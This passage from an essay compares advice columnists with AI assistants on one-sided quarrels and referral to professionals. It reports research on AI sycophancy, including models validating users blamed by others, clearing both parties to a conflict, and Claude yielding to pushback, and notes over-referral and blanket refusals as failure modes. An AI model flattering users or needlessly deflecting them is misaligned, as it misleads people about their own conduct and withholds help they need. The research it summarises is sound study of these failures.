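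The most common advice was to talk. In 1970 Grant told a wife in a sexless marriage to communicate more openly with her husband. Seven years later she told a husband in a similar position that there must have been "a gradual inability to tell each other how you feel", and that the answer lay there. Giving the wife and the husband the same advice is a small sign of even-handedness, though they were from different couples. Talking also lets the partner who didn't write in correct the letter writer's account.

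### When the letter-writer was the wronged one

Advice to look at your own part in a quarrel assumes that you played a part in it. In 1967 a woman who had separated from her husband and was now expecting his child wrote to Grant. Grant reminded her that marrying had been her choice and that it "carries continuing responsibilities". She added that couples had to stop "grasping childishly" at their differences as excuses for escape. This couple may have separated only over differences, but if the woman had left for a graver reason and been too ashamed to write it down, Grant was calling her fear childish.

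In January 1977 another woman wrote that her husband demanded sex twice a day. Woman's Own headed the exchange "He Becomes Bad-Tempered", and Grant replied that the problem did not need a doctor, "just ordinary human understanding". If the husband lost his temper when she refused, as the heading suggests, she needed to hear that she was entitled to refuse. Grant did not tell her this, and she could not have learned it from the law, because English courts did not recognise rape within marriage until 1991.

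Loughran does not trace what became of these women, so the harm is an inference, though a fairly safe one. Grant's principle that both partners always contribute to the bad parts of a marriage is reasonable for a couple who bicker but wrong for a wife whose husband beats her. Marie Manning made a similar mistake in 1898, when she suggested a quiet talk about money to a wife whose husband had tripped her to the floor. The impatience with helplessness was risky for the same reason. A woman who writes that she can't help her situation may be dodging responsibility, or she may have no money and nowhere to go, and the two can look alike in a short letter.

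### How ELEPHANT measures taking the asker's side

AI assistants tend to make the opposite mistake. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, measured it with a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with rules for scoring the answers. They took from the sociologist Erving Goffman the idea of "face", the image of themselves that people hope others will accept. Social sycophancy, as they define it, is protecting the user's face more than the situation warrants. Earlier tests looked for agreement with false statements, such as that Nice is the capital of France, and a quarrel seldom contains anything so easy to check. ELEPHANT has four measures:

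- **Validation:** the answer affirms the user's feelings or point of view.
- **Indirectness:** the answer hedges or offers vague suggestions in place of clear guidance.
- **Framing:** the answer accepts the user's description of the situation without questioning it.
- **Moral sycophancy:** the model tells each party to the same conflict that they are not in the wrong.

The researchers put 3,027 open-ended requests for advice to 11 models from 2024 and 2025. They also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and other users vote on who was at fault. In every post they chose, the voters had blamed the writer. Another model, GPT-4o, checked each answer for validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. Its judgments matched the majority view of three human annotators at least 83% of the time. A model's score for a trait is the share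 of its answers with that trait minus the share of human answers to the same questions with it, so a score of zero means that the model flatters in that way as often as people do.

On the open requests, 72% of the models' answers validated the user, compared with 22% of the human ones. The models were indirect in 84% of answers and the humans in 21%. The gap was smallest for accepting the asker's framing, which the models did in 88% of answers and the humans in 60%. On posts where Reddit users had blamed the writer, the models protected the writer's self-image about 46 percentage points more often than human commenters did. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was the exception, validating these writers about as often as humans did and questioning their framing more.

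The human answers in this comparison came from professional advice columnists and top-voted Reddit replies. Both kinds of adviser write for onlookers, who enjoy a blunt answer and may vote for it. A friend talking in private would probably say "I can see why you're upset" more than 22% of the time, so the difference between public and private advice likely explains some of the gap. The indirectness measure is also a problem, because an answer that kept OpenAI's promise not to tell people whether to leave a boyfriend could easily count as indirect.

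A hedged answer can still favour one interpretation. *What Did They Mean?* (2026), a study of how models interpret ambiguous social situations, found that 63 of 72 replies used words such as "maybe" or "it seems" but organised the whole answer around one favoured reading. A user who asks whether her boyfriend's silence means he is angry may come away sure that it does, even though the assistant said only that it might.

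### Telling both sides they are right

Moral sycophancy is the measure closest to the problem of the one-sided account, and it does not need a human baseline. The researchers took 1,591 posts whose writers Reddit users had cleared, had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's side, and asked the models for a one-word verdict on each version. On average the models cleared both parties in 48% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for one of Meta's Llama models. In one pair, a mother had called her daughter "young and stupid" during an argument about birth control, and the daughter afterwards refused to help her. GPT-4o cleared the daughter when given her side of the story and the mother when given hers.

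This test is fair only if the two versions contain the same facts. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang checked the retold posts and found that 52% had lost important details. Using only the faithful retellings lowered the measured rate of moral sycophancy by 13 points, though it stayed substantial. If a retelling leaves out the worst thing its narrator did, "not in the wrong" may be a good answer to the story as told. A person who read just one version could make the same mistake as the model, although Cheng and colleagues write that humans would endorse only one side of a conflict.

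Retelling a story doesn't always help the narrator, either. In one scenario from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), a narrator questions a girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which has made her anxious before. Three of four models at first blamed nobody. When the researchers changed how the story was told, the verdict changed 26 times, and 24 of those changes turned the narrator from innocent to blameworthy. Being swayed by how a story is told is a broader problem than flattery.

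Newer models still have the problem. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the tests on ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Most researchers send questions to a model through a developers' interface, but the public uses a website or an app, where the company adds its own instructions. Klem and Peters tried both, with 1,000 posts and 1,000 pairs of opposed accounts. On all four measures combined, ChatGPT's sycophancy rate rose from 64% through the developers' interface to 82% on the website, Claude's from 45% to 64%, and Gemini's from 47% to 57%. If this pattern is general, studies that use the developers' interface understate how much models flatter ordinary users.

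DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern, clearing both parties in 82% of pairs through the developers' interface and in 43% on its website. Klem and Peters suggest that Chinese norms of social harmony may partly explain this, but they could not identify which feature of any website caused the difference. Companies also change their sites without notice, so the figures apply only to the time of the study.

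### What flattery does to the quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, mostly the same team (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such answers affect the people who receive them. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels in which Reddit users had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own, such as one about boundaries in a relationship or about leaving somebody out, and discussed it with an assistant for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the assistant either to support them or to disapprove.

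Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table shows how much the flattering answer changed these ratings on average, compared with the disapproving one.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
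| Imagined quarrel, adviser labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In relative terms, willingness to repair was 28%, 21% and 10% lower. The effect was smallest for people's own quarrels, perhaps because they already had a view of what happened, but a single conversation was enough to produce it. Participants in the imagined quarrels also wrote a message to the other person. About 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. The flattering replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. That may explain their effect, since the other person wasn't there to give their side.

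People rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they also trusted the flattering assistant 8% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair". Labelling the adviser as human raised people's trust in it, but flattery swayed their judgement of the quarrel just as much when they believed the adviser was an AI. A "written by AI" label is therefore unlikely to protect people from being swayed by flattery.

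The weakness of the experiments is that they compare two extremes. In the first version of the paper, posted in 2025 under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues quote the instructions for the live chat. One assistant was to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". There was no neutral assistant, partly because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the second assistant's disapproval rather than the first's approval. Nobody had established who was at fault in the live-chat quarrels, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may have owed no apology. The researchers also measured only what people intended straight afterwards, not what they later did.

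Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) offer some contrary evidence in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave AI advice to 1,500 people across 30 kinds of economic choice. Although the advice was sycophantic, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, apparently because they discounted the flattery and used the information that came with it. A saver can learn something about interest rates from a flattering assistant, but in a quarrel the most useful information is usually what the other person would say, which the assistant does not have.

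### Anthropic's retraining of Claude

Anthropic's April 2026 study of conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance is the main evidence from real use. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall and in 25% of those about relationships, which would be about 1,100 conversations in its sample. Only spirituality had a higher rate, at 38%. In some of the relationship conversations, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, based only on the user's account. In others, it helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to.

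Claude was also sycophantic more often when users pushed back, in 18% of those conversations compared with 9% of those without pushback. But pushback explains little of its sycophancy about relationships. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations and in an average of 15% on other subjects. If the 18% and 9% rates had applied whatever the topic, Claude would have been sycophantic in about 11% of relationship conversations, well short of the actual 25%. Either pushback sways Claude much more when the subject is a partner, or Claude is already too agreeable on that subject before anyone pushes back. The company's researchers think the combination of pushback and a one-sided story makes it hard for Claude to stay neutral.

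Anthropic's researchers trained new models on invented scenarios based on the ways users had got Claude to side with them, such as criticising its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. To test the result, they took real conversations, shared by users with the company, in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. They gave the start of each conversation to the new model as if it had written the earlier replies, and graded what it wrote next. This is a hard test because a model tends to stay consistent with what it seems to have said already. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. The rate also fell for other kinds of guidance, and in a second new model, Claude Mythos Preview.

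In a case Anthropic described, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the texts themselves were not clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Grant had read the 16-year-old's letter in much the same way.

The test used only conversations that had gone wrong before, so the halving does not mean that the everyday rate fell from 25% to 12.5%. Another Claude model did the grading, and staff checked a small part of it by hand. The results would not reveal any blind spot that the grader shares with the models it grades. Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the fall came from the new training data, because much else changes between models. Klem and Peters put Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 64% on its website, but they counted comforting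 words and softened criticism as sycophancy, so their figure and Anthropic's 25% measure different things.

### One quarrel, told twice

Suppose a married couple, Nell and Owen, each ask an assistant about the same row. Nell writes that Owen secretly took £3,000 out of their joint savings for his brother and lied when she asked about it. Owen writes that Nell went through his phone and then told his whole family that his brother was in debt. Everything in both accounts is true, but Nell leaves out the phone and Owen leaves out the savings.

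A flattering assistant tells Nell that Owen betrayed her trust and owes her an apology. It tells Owen that Nell invaded his privacy and owes him one, so each waits for the other to apologise. The assistant is right that both of them did something wrong. Its mistake is to infer from one person's wrongdoing that the other did nothing wrong. Nell's complaint about Owen, for example, is no evidence about her own behaviour.

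Consistent advice would apply the same rules to whoever is asking. Spouses should not secretly give away shared savings, read each other's messages or broadcast a relative's debts. The assistant can tell Nell plainly that, if things happened as she describes, Owen was wrong to hide the loan. It should then ask how she found out, what she did next and what Owen says about it. Once she mentions the phone, it should say just as plainly that she was wrong to read Owen's messages. Owen should get the same two judgements, in the opposite order. The practical advice will differ, because Owen has to own up to the money and Nell to the phone. But if they compared their answers, neither spouse should be able to use theirs against the other.

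Sometimes the user will leave out the worst part even when the assistant asks. The two replies will then differ, and the assistant can only make clear how much its advice depends on the user's version of events. Consistent advice also doesn't have to blame both people equally. If Owen had emptied the bank account so that Nell could not afford to leave him, her looking through his phone would be a minor matter, and advice to sit down and talk could put her in danger.

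Columnists had a reason to pass the kitchen-table test, because a husband might open the paper and recognise himself. Assistants write for one person at a time, and some people use the replies against the other person in a quarrel. In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), a study of young American adults, a participant who was preparing to confront somebody said, "ChatGPT agrees, and I feel more confident". In *ASIDE* (2026), a study of couples' use of AI after conflicts, one woman said that her partner's assistant had kept "exaggerating and deepening the conflict" when it had only his version. She feared ending up with "two AIs analyzing the conflict rather than two people understanding each other".

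Users can correct for some of this by describing the quarrel as if it had happened to strangers. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote posts in the third person, the gap between GPT-4o's level of validation and the human level fell from 76 points to 32 on posts whose writers Reddit had blamed. But GPT-4o still cleared both parties in 35% of the paired accounts, compared with 40% before. Writing in the third person hides which party is the user, whom the model might otherwise favor, but it doesn't restore the facts that the user left out.

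### Warmth, and users who are right

An adviser can be affectionate towards Nell and still be firm about the phone. In the experiment that varied the tone, a friendly reply and a machine-like one with the same verdict had the same effect on how people judged the quarrel. *FIGS* (2026), a proposal for testing longer conversations, gives one score for whether the model's judgements follow the evidence and another for whether it acknowledges the user's feelings accurately and respectfully. In one of its examples, a user suspects a colleague of missing a deadline on purpose. A model may rightly explain that lateness does not prove intent but ignore the user's frustration, and a test for sycophancy alone would count that cold reply as an improvement.

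Warmth is harder to separate from flattery when training a model than when writing advice. Klem and Peters cite Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training models to be warmer can make them more sycophantic. A company that wants its assistant to sound like a good friend therefore has to check that the assistant will still disagree with users.

Some users are also right, and an assistant that gives way to them is correcting a mistake. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) tested what happens when users challenge a model's answers. When the model had too little space to finish its reasoning, good and bad changes of answer rose and fell together. With enough space, it corrected wrong answers more often than it abandoned right ones. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that, on factual questions, models that deferred less to the user also tended to be less influenced by sources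 described as reliable, such as a textbook or an expert.

An assistant rarely has a textbook to check relationship advice against, so when a user argues, it has to judge whether she has added a fact or only repeated herself more forcefully. If Nell says for the third time that Owen is selfish, the assistant has no new reason to change its advice, but if her third message says that he has hit her, the earlier advice was wrong and the assistant should drop it. Anthropic trained Claude to hold steady when users supply a lot of one-sided detail, but that is all a woman describing years of violence can supply. The company reports how often its new models flattered people, but not how often they held out against someone who was telling the truth.

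## When should an adviser send people to professionals?

An adviser who cannot find out whether a husband is violent can still tell his wife who might help her. Referral means sending someone to a counsellor, doctor, lawyer, charity or other service. It was a routine part of advice columns in America and Britain by the 1980s, and AI assistants do it too, often by giving a helpline number or suggesting a therapist. But an adviser who refers everyone has stopped giving advice, and a referral helps little if the person cannot reach the service or pay for it.

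### How referral became routine

The encyclopedia entry *Advice Columns* gives Marion Clyde McCarroll, the New York journalist who took over the Beatrice Fairfax column in 1945, much of the credit for sending readers to professionals. She did this when they needed more intensive counselling, and her own replies were more down-to-earth than Marie Manning's. The entry says only that her column "is said to have established the precedent" for most later ones. Other columnists had probably referred readers now and then, but McCarroll had more places to send them because marriage counselling in America began only around 1930.

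Esther Lederer put professionals' answers in the column. When she applied to become Ann Landers in 1955, the Chicago Sun-Times gave her sample letters to answer. One came from a homeowner who asked about his rights to the walnuts that fell into his yard from a neighbour's tree. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Advice Columnist Known for Her Wit and Wisdom*, Lederer rang William O. Douglas, a Supreme Court justice she knew from her civic work, who told her the homeowner could do anything with the nuts except sell them. She put a medical question to a doctor at the Mayo Clinic. According to the encyclopedia entry *Landers, Ann*, she also asked the president of Notre Dame, a Catholic university, about marriage between people of different religions. When the managing editor told her she couldn't just make up quotes, she said she hadn't, and he hired her.

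The Jewish Women's Archive's *Ann Landers* calls this use of experts a departure from the traditional column. It suited questions of fact, up to a point. The Texas Center for Legal Ethics' *Opinion 425* cites a rule that warns lawyers who write for the public not to suggest that a general solution fits every similar problem. The law on walnuts, for example, may differ from state to state, and Landers's first column ran in 26 newspapers, so a single answer may not have applied to all her readers.

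No expert, however eminent, could resolve a couple's problems from one letter, so Landers often sent readers with troubled marriages to counsellors and lawyers. In 1985 she became the first journalist to win the Albert Lasker Public Service Award, partly for lobbying Congress to fund cancer research and for referring readers to health agencies.

Her sister, Pauline Phillips, referred many Dear Abby readers to psychologists, clergy and other counsellors. Castro reports that Phillips always investigated a service before referring readers to it. She visited a Gamblers Anonymous meeting in New Jersey, a suicide prevention centre in Los Angeles and a sex clinic in St. Louis run by the researchers Masters and Johnson, disguised in a blond wig. Her letters came from all over the country, so she cannot have checked every local psychologist, but she could check a national organisation once and recommend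 it for years.

### The British charities

British agony aunts often had formal ties to the services they recommended. When Woman's Own first printed Angela Willans's real name in 1979, it introduced her as the only advice columnist on the executive of the National Marriage Guidance Council, which counselled couples and renamed itself Relate in 1988. Loughran found that by 1990 the note about her on the page also listed Brook Advisory Centres, the Samaritans and the Eating Disorders Association. Brook gave young people contraception and advice, and volunteers at the Samaritans listened to people in despair.

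Such ties became common. Ann Lovell of Bella told Loughran that by the late 1980s columnists worked closely with "the big organisations", including the children's charity NSPCC. When the teenage magazine Mizz was about to launch, it asked the Family Planning Association to suggest an agony aunt. The association suggested Tricia Kreitman, who was studying psychosexual therapy and later chaired Brook.

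A columnist who sat on a charity's committee knew what happened to people who went there, but she also had a reason to think well of it. Loughran finds that the range of referrals was narrow, with Woman's Own usually recommending marriage guidance or Brook and rarely mentioning psychotherapy or psychoanalysis. Loyalty may have played some part, but a simpler explanation is that the recommended services were well known and often free, so a reader on a housekeeping allowance could use them.

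### What a useful referral contained

In 1976 an engaged woman wrote to Woman's Own that she was embarrassed and nervous about going to a family planning clinic. Mary Grant pointed her to a leaflet that explained, step by step, what would happen on a first visit. In 1975 a mother whose daughter had asked for contraceptive advice worried that Brook's centres were "rather anti-parent". Grant replied that they welcomed parents and had recently held a "Mothers' Week" to make the point, and told her to ring and ask for an appointment with a counsellor. Both readers already knew that the service existed, but one was nervous about using it and the other distrusted it, so an address alone would not have helped them.

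Grant also tried to match the service to the person. She put cross-dressers in touch with the Beaumont Society, a support group. When a young teenager asked how to get the contraceptive pill without seeing her family doctor, Grant gently suggested that she might not be ready for sex, but still gave her the details of a Brook centre. The centre could help with "emotional worries" as well as contraception.

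A referral also has to fit the person's budget. Landers's advice to "Desperate in Des Moines" to see a lawyer immediately was sound, but a woman whose husband is keeping his income from her also needs a lawyer she can afford. For many people, finding an affordable lawyer is harder than realizing they need one, so an adviser should help with both.

The best referrals also answered the reader's question. In 1966 a wife who did not enjoy sex asked Grant whether this would prevent her from having children. Grant first told her that enjoyment had nothing to do with conceiving. She then offered leaflets and a book list, and suggested a doctor or marriage guidance counsellor who might help with the lack of pleasure. If Grant had sent her straight to the counsellor, the woman would have kept worrying about infertility until the appointment.

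### Readers whom columnists did not refer

Loughran calls columnists' use of counselling services "erratic and restricted". Part of the reason was that many letter-writers had already sought help elsewhere. In 1981 a young woman having an affair with a married man told Willans that she had tried counselling at a youth centre and asked friends and relatives for advice. Willans could have suggested another counsellor without any reader criticising her, but she told the woman to end the affair, because it was making her feel guilty and afraid of hurting other people.

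Other letter-writers, like the couple from January 1979, had rejected help without trying it. Grant recommended a marriage counsellor to them anyway, but first explained why they did not need to agree on the cause of their trouble. Repeating a rejected referral is useful only if the adviser has something new to say about it.

An adviser who refers only some people to professionals has to judge who needs it, and Grant sometimes judged wrongly. The wife whose husband demanded sex twice a day may not have needed a doctor, but if she was afraid of him, she needed to talk to someone who could ask her about that in private. Columnists who referred less often gave most readers more useful answers, but took a greater risk with a few.

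### Columnists who trained as counsellors

Until the last quarter of the twentieth century, nearly all the advisers on British women's magazines were journalists with no training in psychology or care work. Loughran names one exception, Claire Rayner, who had been a nurse. Some of the others tried to teach themselves from textbooks on abnormal psychology, found little in them about ordinary marriages, and gave up.

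From the mid-1980s, more advice columnists took courses. Deidre Sanders of The Sun, who had come from a consumer advice page, studied with the Marriage Guidance Council, among others. When Suzie Hayman started at Essentials in 1988, she decided to "do this properly", so she trained with Relate and worked as a counsellor there for more than seven years. Nick Fisher became the agony uncle at Just Seventeen after writing features about boyfriends. He found the work "anxious-making" because he had no qualification, so he sought information from Brook and other agencies for teenagers, and eventually wrote books on the subject.

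The most likely benefit of training was that columnists learned to recognise problems they could not handle, but it did not turn a problem page into counselling. Hayman knew from her own work with couples that a counsellor could do things in several meetings that she couldn't do on a page.

### What psychologists could say in public

Professional bodies were also deciding whether their members could do what columnists did. The psychiatrist Philip Timms, in *Loose talk*, a 1997 article on ethics and the media, quotes the American Psychological Association's 1953 code, which called it unethical to use psychological techniques for entertainment or for "devious purposes". That rule would have made it hard for a psychologist to defend writing a lively newspaper column.

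By 1981 the association had changed its code to allow psychologists to give personal advice in newspapers and magazines, on radio and television, and by mail. The code required them to use the most current evidence and the highest level of professional judgement, and it still confined individual diagnosis and therapy to a professional relationship. Schafer (2024), in *Media psychology*, dates the loosening to 1992 and writes that some psychologists had ignored the restrictions before then, but the wording Timms quotes shows that much of the loosening had happened by 1981.

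Radio phone-ins had made the old rule hard to keep. Psychologists who worked on them liked to quote George Miller, a former president of the association, who had urged members to "give psychology away". Others thought the results were poor. In 1985 the psychologist Michael Mantell told the association's convention that some of his radio colleagues gave "microwave-quick" advice. Yet according to the Los Angeles Times' *Media Psychology*, a man in Denver who had been planning to kill himself told Mantell that hearing him on the radio had saved his life. The man had found the programme by chance and might never have made an appointment.

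The Association for Media Psychology, founded in 1982, drew up guidelines for call-in programmes. Schafer describes a system in which trained staff spoke to callers before they went on air and sent some of them to a crisis service or support group instead. Callers were also told that the conversation was not private and did not replace therapy. Newspaper columnists had no equivalent, because a letter's writer might have been waiting for days before the columnist opened it.

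The disclaimers may have been hard to believe. Timms cites a study of six American radio shows, which found that the psychologists talked most like therapists and the callers most like therapy patients. He also cites a review that found little evidence of harm and reported that most callers considered the experience neutral or helpful.

The current American rule for psychologists who give public advice in print, on the internet or by other electronic means is standard 5.04, which *Standard 5* (2014) reproduces in full. They must take precautions to ensure that what they say is based on their professional knowledge, training or experience, fits the accepted literature and practice, and is consistent with the rest of the code. They must also not suggest that they have formed a professional relationship with the recipient. Someone who believes she has become a patient may expect confidentiality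 and follow-up, and may stop looking for help elsewhere.

The American Psychiatric Association, which represents psychiatrists, approved its own *Guidelines for Psychiatrists Working with the Communications Media* in February 1977. Under the guidelines in place by 1982, psychiatrists were not to diagnose callers but could ask questions that would help them suggest a referral. They were also not to give professional opinions on public figures they had not examined. Timms thinks this principle is sound because he believes a psychiatrist's authority to comment on an individual comes solely from having met and talked with that person. Applied to a marriage, the same principle would stop an adviser from diagnosing an absent husband. In a similar example, Anthropic says Claude should not agree that a user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side.

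None of these codes binds an AI assistant, which belongs to no profession. They can influence it only through the people who build it. The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), a draft revision of the code, covers artificial intelligence. Its principles include a request that psychologists who help to create conversational AI make reasonable efforts to keep it consistent with them, but the association cannot enforce these principles. The revision was still under discussion in August 2026, according to the association's *Ethics Committee Presents*, a programme for its annual convention.

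### Arguments for and against referring

An unqualified adviser can do damage by playing the expert. In the early 1950s the film magazine Photoplay ran an advice column under the name of the actress Claudette Colbert, though somebody else probably wrote it. "Maureen A." asked whether her boyfriend Bob was sincere. The columnist, who had never met Bob or his mother, replied that some men, "usually the sons of dominant mothers", go along with a woman for a long time and then rebel "with great fury". A therapist couldn't have learned any more about Bob from the letter alone, but could have invited Maureen in and asked her about him.

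A counsellor who sees a couple together can hear from the partner who didn't write in, which makes referral one of the few real remedies for a one-sided account. A counsellor can also see someone again the next week, whereas a column's answer usually ends the exchange. Serres, Lampe and Henriksen (2012), in *A Radio Call-in Program*, report that critics of on-air counselling worried particularly about the lack of follow-up, because a suicidal caller might need it.

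But referral is also an easy way to avoid answering, and it protects the adviser from blame, because nobody complains that a columnist was too quick to suggest a doctor. The person who asked may take this to mean that her problem is too much for the one adviser she dared to tell. If she only wanted to know whether to invite her sister to the wedding, she still doesn't have an answer.

A referral also fails if the person never goes. Serres and colleagues give rare figures on this, from a survey of listeners to a weekly programme on a Christian radio network in Texas. Listeners phoned in questions, mostly about relationships, and a producer read them out for a counsellor or other professional to answer, much as in an advice column. Of 549 people who gave usable responses, 92 said that listening had led them to seek counselling in person. Another 77 said they had not gone but would like to,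 which is nearly half of the 169 who had gone or wanted to go. The researchers did not ask why, but suggest money and stigma as possible reasons.

*Landers, Ann* says that her frequent advice to seek counselling removed some of the stigma of therapy, but it offers no evidence. The radio listeners in the survey did report a change of this kind. On a five-point scale, their average opinion of counselling was 3.55 before they started listening and 4.45 afterwards. However, they gave both ratings at the same time, and people who like a programme may exaggerate how much it changed them. The station had sent the survey to about 16,000 people on its mailing list, asking only those who had heard the programme to reply, and 599 did. Those listeners already trusted the station and wanted counselling that fitted their faith. Landers may well have had a similar effect on some of her readers, but the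 survey can't show how many.

### How assistants respond to suicidal users

Developers have done the most to make assistants refer people who are at risk of suicide. In August 2025 OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT to refer users who express suicidal intent to the 988 crisis line in the United States. In Britain it recommends the Samaritans, as Willans did. OpenAI also admitted that this training could weaken over a long conversation, so ChatGPT might give the right number when a user first mentioned suicide but break the company's rules many messages later.

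In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million of roughly 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company had consulted more than 170 clinicians and tested an updated GPT-5 on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. It graded 91% of the new model's answers acceptable, compared with 77% for the previous version. When the clinicians judged answers to sensitive conversations, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so some of the remaining failures may be matters of opinion.

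Anthropic reported in December 2025 that a classifier checks Claude conversations for signs of suicide risk and shows the user a banner with helplines. The helplines come from ThroughLine, a company that maintains a list of verified helplines for more than 170 countries. Phillips did this kind of checking herself, disguised in a blond wig. It is easier to confirm that a helpline is genuine than to find out how it treats callers. The classifier is similar to the screening on radio phone-ins, except that the conversation with Claude can continue after the banner appears.

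Anthropic's tests from the same month also showed that long conversations were harder. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to about 99% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86% of longer test conversations, up from 56% for Opus 4.1, released a few months earlier. Newer assistants have since replaced all these models, so the figures are better evidence that long conversations are difficult than of how often assistants fail in them now. Checking whether an assistant gives a phone number in reply to one alarming message will miss most of this difficulty.

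*Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (McBain et al., 2025) tested whether AI assistants' willingness to answer questions about suicide matched the risk. Clinicians sorted 30 questions by how dangerous a direct answer might be, and the researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the three answered the most dangerous questions directly, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest ones. Between these extremes, the assistants did not reliably distinguish between levels of risk. People in distress often ask questions in this middle range, and a refusal can withhold ordinary information, such as how to help a friend who is having suicidal thoughts.

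### Partner violence and ordinary quarrels

Neither company's 2025 report gave a figure for partner violence, which is harder to detect than suicidal thinking. Someone thinking about suicide may say so in a sentence that a classifier can catch, but a wife may write only that her husband gets bad-tempered and ask how to keep him happy. The assistant has to notice what she has not said and ask, for example, whether she can safely refuse him.

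The choice of service matters more for abuse than for most problems. The standard referral for an unhappy marriage is to a couples counsellor, both in advice columns and probably in much of a model's training data. Domestic violence organisations advise against joint counselling with an abusive partner, because the victim may not be able to speak freely in front of him and he may punish her later for what she said. She needs a specialist helpline or refuge, advice on leaving safely, and perhaps a lawyer. She also needs to know whether her partner can read her phone, since the conversation with the assistant may still be on it. An evaluation that only checked whether the assistant "recommended professional help" would give a referral to a helpline the same mark as a referral to a couples counsellor.

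An assistant should be slower to suggest professional help for ordinary quarrels. Nell and Owen, the imaginary couple who fell out over £3,000 and a searched phone, may not need a professional at all. If the assistant ends both their conversations by suggesting therapy, it adds nothing to its advice about the money or the phone. But counselling is a sensible suggestion if they have had the same row every month for three years, which the assistant can find out by asking.

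A fair test would therefore use matched cases. In one, a husband sulks when his wife goes out with friends. In the other, he also keeps her bank card and has threatened her about going out again. A good assistant should discuss the first as a disagreement and suggest specialist help in the second. Giving both wives a helpline number would be defensive, and giving it to neither would miss the danger in the second case. Raising the overall referral rate would only replace missed danger with needless referrals.

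### People with no professional to turn to

Anthropic studied people seeking guidance from Claude and found high-stakes conversations particularly in legal, parenting, health and financial matters. They covered topics such as immigration, infant care, medication doses and credit card debt. In these conversations, Claude generally acknowledged its limits and recommended human guidance, though Anthropic did not publish how often. Some users replied that they had come to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional.

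The same study found that 22% of people mentioned having sought support elsewhere, whether from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. Others may have done so without mentioning it, so the figure doesn't show how many had nobody. When users do say where else they have looked for help, an assistant should take it into account. If a woman says she has been on a waiting list for counselling since March, recommending again that she find a counsellor doesn't help her and shows that the assistant wasn't paying attention.

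Agony aunts knew this kind of reader well and gave her advice she could follow with what she had. An assistant can do more for her, because it can ask where she lives, what she can pay and what she has already tried. If it can search the web, it can look for a free clinic or a charity with evening hours. It can also help her write down what to say when she rings, much as Grant's leaflet prepared the nervous bride for the clinic.

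Contact details have to be right, and a model working from memory may get them wrong. The American National Eating Disorders Association closed its telephone helpline in 2023, but older web pages still recommend it, and a model trained on those pages could still give out the number. A columnist with an old address book could make the same mistake, but the charity or an annoyed reader would soon have written in to correct it. Someone who gets a dead number from an assistant late at night may give up looking for help.

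If no service is available, the assistant still has to decide how much to say. This is easy for a quarrel about money, because it can give its full advice and mention counselling as something to try if a place comes up. If a woman is planning to leave a violent husband, incomplete advice may be dangerous, but with no advice she would have to plan alone. The assistant can explain the known risks, help her think about documents, money and where to sleep, and keep looking for a person who can take over. Anthropic says it plans to create evaluations for high-stakes subjects, with particular attention to people who have no fallback. A reply that only tells such a person to consult a professional ought to fail those evaluations.

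## Did advice columns enforce social norms or loosen them?

Any advice about a marriage rests on some view of what husbands and wives owe each other. A social norm is a shared view of how people ought to behave, which they enforce through approval and disapproval. A columnist with millions of readers could strengthen a norm by scolding a letter writer who had broken it, or weaken it by answering her kindly. Feminist scholars accused columnists of mostly strengthening norms, while moral conservatives accused them of weakening norms.

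### Marriage advice in New Zealand, 1950

*‘… you married “for better or worse”, didn’t you?’* (Brewer, 2014) covers every "Ask Lou Lockheart" column that the New Zealand Woman's Weekly printed in 1950. The columnist, whose identity is unknown and whose name was probably a pseudonym, answered 231 letters that year, 34 of them only about marital problems. A wife who left her husband then risked a great deal. If he contested the divorce, a court had to decide who was at fault, and newspapers could report the details. A state grant for deserted mothers was not available to divorced ones.

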